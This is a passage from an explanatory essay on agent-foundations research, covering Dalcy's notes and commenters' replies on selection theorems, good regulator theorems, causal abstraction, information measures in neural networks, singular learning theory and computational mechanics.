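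A more basic objection is that real agents don't receive a description of each intervention and have to notice changes through their senses. One of the paper's authors agreed that this setup was unnatural, but replied that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder than adapting to a known one, so any agent that manages it must also have learned the model. This is sound for agents that do manage it. But if their senses don't reveal the change, all agents may be unable to keep their regret low, and then the theorem wouldn't apply to any of them.

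The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most real tasks, and later work has relaxed it. A commenter had suggested to Dalcy that you could drop the assumption and recover only the variables that the decision doesn't affect. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and transforms products. Dalcy had planned a third post on relaxing one of the main assumptions, but Dalcy's profile did not list it as of October 2025.

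The result still doesn't show what is inside the agent, because Ceriscioli and Mohan also extract the causal knowledge by querying the agent's policies. A fine enough table of umbrella decisions would give the same switching points as an agent that reasons about the weather.

Dalcy's best argument concerns the choice of variables. The algorithm would produce one graph if you questioned a person about sodium intake, blood pressure and arterial stiffness, and a different graph if you questioned the same person about dietary habits, cardiovascular risk and life expectancy. If the person has a world model, it should have its own variables, regardless of which ones the experimenter asks about. Dalcy therefore reads the theorem as a way to find out what an agent implicitly believes about causes, in terms of variables someone else chose, and considers that "a very cool result" in its own right.

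### Adding a second node

Dalcy identifies one theorem in agent foundations with a structural conclusion, Wentworth's "gooder regulator" theorem. It splits the regulator into two nodes. The first receives X and passes a message to the second, which also receives the choice of game and then acts. Because the first node has no information about which game will be chosen, its message has to be useful for all of them.

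Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time, and the first node sees ten flips. There are 1,024 possible sequences, but the probability that the coin is fair depends only on the number of heads, so there are only 11 possible beliefs. If the games are varied enough for every difference between these beliefs to matter, the message must distinguish all 11. If it also contains nothing superfluous, it is equivalent to the belief. With only one game, such as guessing which coin it is, one bit indicating whether there were at least eight heads would be enough.

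In general, the message must be equivalent to the function s ↦ P(S=s|X), which gives the probability of each state of the system after seeing X. The agent then uses this function to choose its action.

Dalcy had previously called this theorem behavioural too, because it describes only the first node's output. That is true of the node, but the node is inside the agent, so the theorem does constrain what one part of the agent passes to another. The theorem assumes the bottleneck and doesn't explain why an agent would have one. Dalcy concluded that structural theorems need more assumptions of this kind.

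### Matching the agent's graph to the world's

Dalcy then spent five minutes trying to give the agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem more structure. Dalcy represented the whole agent as an unknown causal graph G, with some nodes marked as inputs and outputs, and connected it to the environment's graph E. Dalcy conjectured that if the agent has low regret, G must be an approximate abstraction of E. The approximation should get worse further from the inputs, outputs and utility.

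Dalcy called the conjecture "a very structural claim", and it is, but as stated it doesn't rule out a lookup table. A big enough table has low regret, and its graph can run from inputs to outputs with nothing in between. If very crude abstractions were allowed, the conjecture would hold but be trivial, because you could also collapse most of the environment into one node. A useful version has to limit both the size of the agent and how crude the abstraction can be.

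An earlier note by Dalcy tried to measure how well a system can be abstracted. It uses the same kind of map between causal models as the cholesterol example. Under such a map, every detailed way of carrying out a high-level intervention should have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues (2019) extended such maps to cases where the high-level model is only approximately right.

A system's "abstractability" curve shows, for each number of high-level nodes, the smallest approximation error that a model with that many nodes can achieve. The lower the curve, the easier the system is to abstract. A selection theorem would show that some kind of selection, such as for low regret on changing objectives or for few connections between parts, lowers the curve.

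Dalcy expected the curve of a natural system to have jumps. For example, when two groups of two people interact, a model with two nodes can represent the groups, and one with four can represent the individuals. No three-node model is equally natural, so the best one may just be the two-node model with an extra node that does almost nothing. The error would then barely change between two and three nodes, and drop at four.

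Dalcy immediately noticed that you can merge four binary variables into one node with 16 values, one for each combination, without losing information. Every system therefore has a one-node model with zero error, so the curve is uninformative.

One repair Dalcy suggested was to limit how many values a node may have. Another was to replace the number of nodes with a measure of complexity that counts both nodes and values, if a natural one exists. The simplest candidate is the number of free probabilities in the model. A chain of four binary variables has seven, one for the first variable and two for each of the others, while the merged node has 15. This measure penalises merging when the variables have fairly separate mechanisms. If each variable depends on all the earlier ones, the separate graph also has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, so merging makes no difference.

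Requiring a minimum range of interventions would also help. In the one-node model, you can only set the merged node as a whole, so the model cannot directly represent setting the first variable and letting the other three respond.

Dalcy's third repair was to have both models make predictions and compare their complexity using singular learning theory. Dalcy took the idea no further in the note, adding only "I don't know if this makes sense".

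The error also needs a careful definition. According to *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025), most existing definitions of causal abstraction fail when detailed interventions with different effects correspond to the same high-level intervention. This happened with total cholesterol, and it would happen at most points on Dalcy's curve. The paper proposes a more general definition that handles such cases. That makes the vertical axis easier to define, but we still don't know which complexity measure to use for the horizontal axis.

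### Short programs and optimal predictors

One reply to Dalcy's October note proposed measuring an agent's complexity by the length of a program, because a program has a structure, while a function describes only behaviour. The commenter starts with a program A that is agent-like by design, in that it explicitly maximises utility. If another program can be described as A with certain changes, the length of that description is an upper limit on its distance from A. The commenter argued that a program that behaves like A and is only slightly longer is probably A with small changes, but added that the argument needs "like 200 pages of clarification".

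This does exclude very large tables. A table with an answer for every combination of 30 binary inputs has over a billion entries, and a program that computes the answers could be far shorter. The commenter's link to real systems is weaker, because the number of bits a trained network takes up is known but usually large. A network with a million 16-bit parameters takes up 16 million bits, which is enough to store a yes-or-no answer for every combination of 23 binary inputs. To exclude a table of that size, you would also have to show that training favours descriptions much shorter than the network's size allows.

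The same commenter then suggested proving the behavioral and structural results separately. You would first prove that the agent must behave in a certain way, then derive its structure from that result and an assumption about how it is built. This describes the gooder regulator theorem well.

The commenter also thought that any class of structures, such as programs or causal models, has a natural measure of simplicity, the length of a description. Structures more complicated than the one you are looking for would then be exponentially less likely, so you would only have to rule out unexpected structures of similar or shorter length. But adding ten bits to a description's length multiplies the number of possible strings by 1,024. Even if only some of the longer strings produce the right behaviour, the preference for short descriptions has to be strong enough to outweigh their number, and the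 commenter didn't show that selection has such a preference.

A different answer comes from computational mechanics, the study of how much a system must remember to predict a process. If an agent's reward depends only on predicting a sequence, and it predicts optimally, its internal state must track what the past implies about the future. Two histories that require different predictions must leave the agent in different states, because it predicts from its internal state alone.

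This does constrain the inside of a predictor, and Shai, Marzen and colleagues found evidence of such states in trained language-model architectures (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*). But a predictor that stored the entire history would also meet the requirement. The structure is unique only if you also require the predictor to be as small as possible. The commenter knew of no worked-out version for agents that act as well as predict.

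Another commenter suggested drawing the agent at many points in time and looking for the good regulator pattern at different timescales, but only sketched the idea. Jeremy Gillen, who later worked on the natural latent proofs, favoured making more assumptions. For example, people sometimes conclude that an agent couldn't store a utility function over all possible worlds, when it could do so by exploiting some regularity in the problem. Gillen thought the hard part was finding the right assumptions, because it is easy to simplify the problem until the answer is useless.

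## How could structure in the world be traced into a trained neural network?

You can look up every parameter and every activation (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) in a trained neural network. In the October 2024 note on selection theorems, Dalcy called this kind of description "very rich" compared with an agent drawn as a single node. The difficulty is connecting these numbers to the world that produced the training data.

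### Three bits in every layer

Mutual information is the obvious tool. Information bottleneck methods, for example, use it to look for features that retain little information about the input but a lot about what the network has to predict. In *What's the Right Way to think about Information Theoretic quantities in Neural Networks?* (January 2025), Dalcy asked how this could make sense for an ordinary network, which always gives the same output for the same input.

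Suppose a network's input is one of the eight three-bit strings, each equally likely, and every layer is invertible. You can then recover the input from any layer's activations, so every layer has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of mutual information with the input, whether the weights are trained or random.

Suppose the task is to decide whether the number of 1s in a 3-bit input is odd or even. No single bit or pair of bits gives any clue. If a layer replaces the third bit with one that records whether the count is odd or even, you can read the answer directly. The layer is still invertible and still has 3 bits, so mutual information doesn't measure the improvement. The problem is worse with continuous inputs, because the mutual information between an input and a continuous feature computed exactly from it is infinite.

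One commenter asked which variables the mutual information was meant to be between, and what was already known. The third and eighth tokens (pieces of text) that a language model writes share a finite amount of information, because the model picks each token partly at random. Dalcy agreed, but wanted to know how a fixed network processes its input.

A common fix is to sort activations into bins or add noise to them. Dalcy had thought this ad hoc, since the answer depends on the bins and mixes up information with geometry. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 7, and you add noise drawn uniformly from −0.4 to 0.4. The values remain distinguishable, so you still have 3 bits. If the next layer divides everything by ten, the same noise makes neighbouring values overlap, and only 0.70 bits are left.

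A commenter argued that this kind of squeezing matters because even an invertible map changes the continuous version of entropy if it pushes features closer together, and features close together are harder to use. The argument changed Dalcy's mind about binning, which now seemed to capture "something real".

Dalcy then found a problem with adding noise only during measurement. If a third layer multiplies by ten, the activation again runs from 0 to 7, and the measured information rises from 0.70 back to 3 bits. Dalcy wanted information to be lost gradually from layer to layer, which requires every layer to add its own noise so that later layers magnify the earlier noise along with the signal.

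Noise in the weights would have this effect. Dalcy had read papers that measure information this way and found them ad hoc too. A commenter called Dmitry defended the general approach. You treat the weights as random, with better-performing weights more probable, and choose a temperature that sets how much extra loss you tolerate. Dalcy objected that this averages over too much. Two networks can perform equally well using different circuits, so you learn little from the average about the circuit in the network you are studying.

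The compromise was to consider only weights close to the trained ones. Dalcy thought this "basically is the right way", and came to find the papers on noisy weights "a lot more reasonable than I originally thought". Dmitry warned that even nearby weights might not preserve the features of interest, in which case you would have to hold those features fixed as well. That requires knowing which features matter before you can measure anything.

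None of this helps with the odd-or-even task. Noise of up to 0.4 leaves the original and rewritten bits equally readable, so both layers still have 3 bits. Usable information does distinguish the layers, because it counts only what a limited class of readers can extract. For readers that can look at only one activation at a time, the usable information about the answer rises from 0 bits to 1.

Dalcy complained that someone has to choose the class of readers. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of activations, are a natural but still arbitrary choice. Another commenter recommended training a second network to estimate the mutual information, and had tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into twenty bits. In effect, this also measures usable information, because the estimate can only include what the second network extracts.

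### Symmetric data and redundant parameters

A good measure of information would still not explain why training should produce a network whose internal structure reflects structure in the data. Singular learning theory, which applies Bayesian statistics to models with redundant parameters, offers a possible explanation.

If a model has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and its loss exceeds the minimum by a² + b², the parameters with a loss within 0.0001 of the minimum form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If the loss instead exceeds the minimum by a², b makes no difference, and the parameters within the same margin form a strip with an area of 0.04. Bayesian learning spreads probability over all parameters according to how well they fit the data. If a model contained both regions, the strip would therefore get over 100 times as much probability as the disc, even though the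 best parameters in each fit equally well.

The learning coefficient λ describes how fast this area shrinks. The volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the best is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so λ is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. With n data points, a region's probability falls roughly as n^(−λ), so 100 times as much data makes the strip's advantage ten times larger. According to *Patterning* (2026), the coefficient therefore determines which of several equally accurate solutions Bayesian learning favours.

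Some redundancy comes from the network's design. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and otherwise pass them on unchanged, you can double the weights in one layer and halve them in the next without changing the output. Dalcy understood this part, but not how the data affect the coefficient. In a note from about September 2025, Dalcy worked through a toy example:

p(x|θ) ∝ exp(⟨θ, T(x)⟩)

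Here T(x) is a fixed list of features of the input x, and θ gives each feature a weight. Suppose the data have a symmetry, so that transforming x by any element g of a group G leaves its probability unchanged. Suppose also that transforming x changes the features by a matrix ρ(g), so T(gx) = ρ(g)T(x). If θ* fits the data perfectly, then

p(x|θ*) = p(gx|θ*) = p(x|ρ(g)ᵀθ*).

The first step uses the symmetry of the data. The second moves the matrix from the features to the weights, so that a change in the parameters acts like a change in the input. Dalcy illustrates this with someone picking out objects in an image. If their visual cortex changed so that every colour looked slightly different, the effect would be the same as if the colours in the world had shifted. Neither change would affect their answer if it doesn't depend on the exact hue.

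Dalcy concluded that if G is a continuous group, an upper bound on the learning coefficient falls by a quarter of the group's dimension. This doesn't follow, because ρ(g)ᵀθ* can be the same point as θ*. Let x be a compass direction, let T(x) be its cosine and sine, and let the data be spread evenly over all directions. The only θ that gives an even spread is (0, 0), and rotation doesn't move it. The loss rises in every direction from there, so the coefficient is 1, as for any two parameters without redundancy, whereas Dalcy's claim would make it at most 3/4.

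The same thing happens whenever the features are affinely independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is constant unless all the weights are zero. Each distribution then has exactly one θ, as *Robust Matrix Completion with Mixed Data Types* (2020) explains in its review of such models. If the features are not affinely independent, θ* can change without changing the distribution, but it has the same freedom when the data have no symmetry. So with fixed features, symmetry in the data never lowers the coefficient.

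The figure of one quarter should also be corrected to one half. Dalcy's bound counts 1/2 for each direction in which the loss curves upwards and 1/4 for each direction in which it doesn't, since the loss might still rise there as a fourth power. But the loss doesn't rise at all along an exact symmetry, so that direction should count as 0, a reduction of 1/2. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, find this for attention, the part of a transformer that decides which tokens or nodes to draw information from. Attention uses two matrices, and only their product affects the output. If each is 64 by 8, there are 1,024 parameters and a 64-dimensional symmetry, and at full rank the learning coefficient is 480 instead of 512. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, derives the same kind of formula for polynomial networks.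 Under certain conditions, their coefficient is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the symmetry group.

Even a reduction of a half per dimension of the group can be too large. For example, rotations of three-dimensional space form a three-dimensional group, but they only move a vector around a two-dimensional sphere. A finite symmetry, such as swapping left and right in photographs, takes each parameter to only finitely many others, as Varadarajan and colleagues point out, so it gives no reduction.

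Dalcy considered it unrealistic that the toy model responds to the symmetry in the same way for every θ, and suggested features that are themselves learned. The basic idea works better there. You can describe the same compass distributions by a strength a and a preferred direction b:

p(x|a, b) ∝ exp(a cos(x − b))

Turning every input by ten degrees now has the same effect as turning b by ten degrees the other way. If the data favour some direction, both parameters matter and the coefficient is 1. If the data are spread evenly, a is zero and b can be anything, so the coefficient is 1/2. Symmetry in the data can therefore make a parameter redundant, depending on how the model is parametrised.

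Dalcy also hoped to help explain why trained networks contain circuits that reflect the structure of their data. Suppose two settings of the weights fit the data equally well, but only one gives features that respect the symmetry. If that setting is more redundant, Bayesian learning will prefer it. The compass example doesn't show this preference, because every value of b is equally redundant. Showing it would require a flat direction that exists at the symmetric solution but not at the other, and Dalcy's note doesn't construct one.

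A commenter had been looking for a general version of the argument but knew of only a few easy cases. For example, if some pixels are black in every image, the weights attached to them are free to vary. The commenter had hoped that almost any symmetry in the data would reduce to a case like this inside the network, but "never managed to show this" and no longer thought it was true.

Dalcy replied that the effect should depend on the particular algorithm a network implements. The explanation would only work if this were true, because a redundancy that every solution shares gives no reason to prefer any of them. Dalcy also suggested splitting the coefficient into parts according to where the redundancy comes from, then adding or removing symmetries in the data to see which parts change. *Patterning* similarly measures how a network's structure responds to changes in its data.

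All of this concerns Bayesian learning, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent. In a footnote to the October 2024 note, Dalcy called the connection between the two "theoretically yet unjustified". Many algorithms fit the data, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, still includes which one training selects among the questions mathematicians should work on. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* studies the connection empirically by tracking the coefficient throughout a transformer's training, on the hypothesis that redundancy is closely linked to the structures that develop.

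### Working backwards from activations

Another answer to the January 2025 question was to treat a transformer's activations as a process that unfolds from token to token, and measure how much past activations reveal about future ones. This is close to the approach of computational mechanics.

Suppose a source emits 1s and 0s. After a 0 it always emits a 1, and after a 1 it flips a fair coin. Only the last symbol helps you predict the next, so you can group all possible histories into two states according to their last symbol. The smallest optimal predictor, called an epsilon machine, has these two states. It stores 0.918 bits on average, even though the past and future share only 0.252 bits of information.

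An observer who can't see the source's state has to keep a probability for each possible state and update it after every symbol. If you plot these beliefs as points, they often form a fractal. Shai and colleagues knew the sources behind their transformers' training data, so they could calculate the fractals before looking for them in the activations. In a shortform "thoughtdump" about computational mechanics, Dalcy proposes working in reverse, by first looking for fractals in a network's activations and then working out which process in the environment they correspond to. This would link a network's internal concepts to structure in the world, as natural abstractions are meant to do.

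The reverse direction is harder because you don't know the beliefs in advance. If you did, you could fit a map from activations to beliefs and check how well it works. Instead, you have to decide which of the many patterns in the activations are beliefs. Different hidden mechanisms can also produce the same sequence of symbols, so you might recover a good predictor without finding out what generated the data.

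Dalcy was most excited about building these machines on top of one another. An older paper, *The Calculi of Emergence*, describes how to do this with epsilon machines so that each level describes the process more compactly. For example, a finite machine that tracks nested brackets needs a separate state for each depth, so it needs 21 states for depths from 0 to 20. A machine with a stack can add an item for each opening bracket and remove one for each closing bracket, and the same rule works at any depth. Dalcy thought that applying such a method to raw data and getting a hierarchy of abstractions "sounds like natural abstractions in its wildest dreams", but knew of almost no work on it since the original paper.

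One commenter was more cautious, replying that building these machines exactly is "most likely computationally intractable" for realistic cases, though they didn't know of a theorem that proves it. Comparing histories directly would mean comparing about a million sequences for twenty bits, or 125 trillion for just three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The commenter thought an approximate method would have to exploit the particular structure and symmetry of real data.

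The same commenter expected the hierarchy to need entirely different mathematics, because computational mechanics is mainly a theory of hidden Markov models, in which a system moves at random between unseen states. They saw more promise in epsilon transducers, which relate a stream of inputs to a stream of outputs. Dalcy had also suggested using transducers to describe a network one region at a time, but expected the result to be unwieldy.

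Dalcy has a more general account of why methods like this get stuck, which another note credits to an older post. A solution to a theoretical problem often starts out needing infinite computing power, then needs a finite but impractical amount, then runs in polynomial time (growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), and finally becomes practical. The step from impractical to polynomial is usually the hardest because the two kinds of solution work so differently. An impractical algorithm can search through every possible program, and its guarantees hold because the right program is among them, whereas designing a fast algorithm requires understanding what makes this class of problems easier than most and exploiting it.

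Dalcy's example is error-correcting codes. Claude Shannon proved that nearly optimal codes exist, but his construction was too slow to be practical. Turbo codes, which came decades later, are also nearly optimal and are practical. A commenter had proposed program length as a measure of agent structure, and the distinction also explains why Dalcy found it less useful than the commenter did. By "structure", Dalcy usually means the kind of regularity that makes a fast algorithm possible.

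One respondent agreed, but thought that calling it a single gap understated how many separate questions it contains, since they cover most of theoretical computer science. Another would have dropped the polynomial stage, because practical methods don't always run in polynomial time. For example, the simplex method for linear programming can take exponential time in the worst case but is fast on most real problems.

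Exact epsilon machines are impractical. Trained transformers seem to have learned practical predictors, at least for the small sources in Shai and colleagues' experiments, even though nobody chose in advance which regularities they would exploit. Since training has already done much of the search, it makes sense to look for predictors in a network's activations before trying to reconstruct them from raw data.
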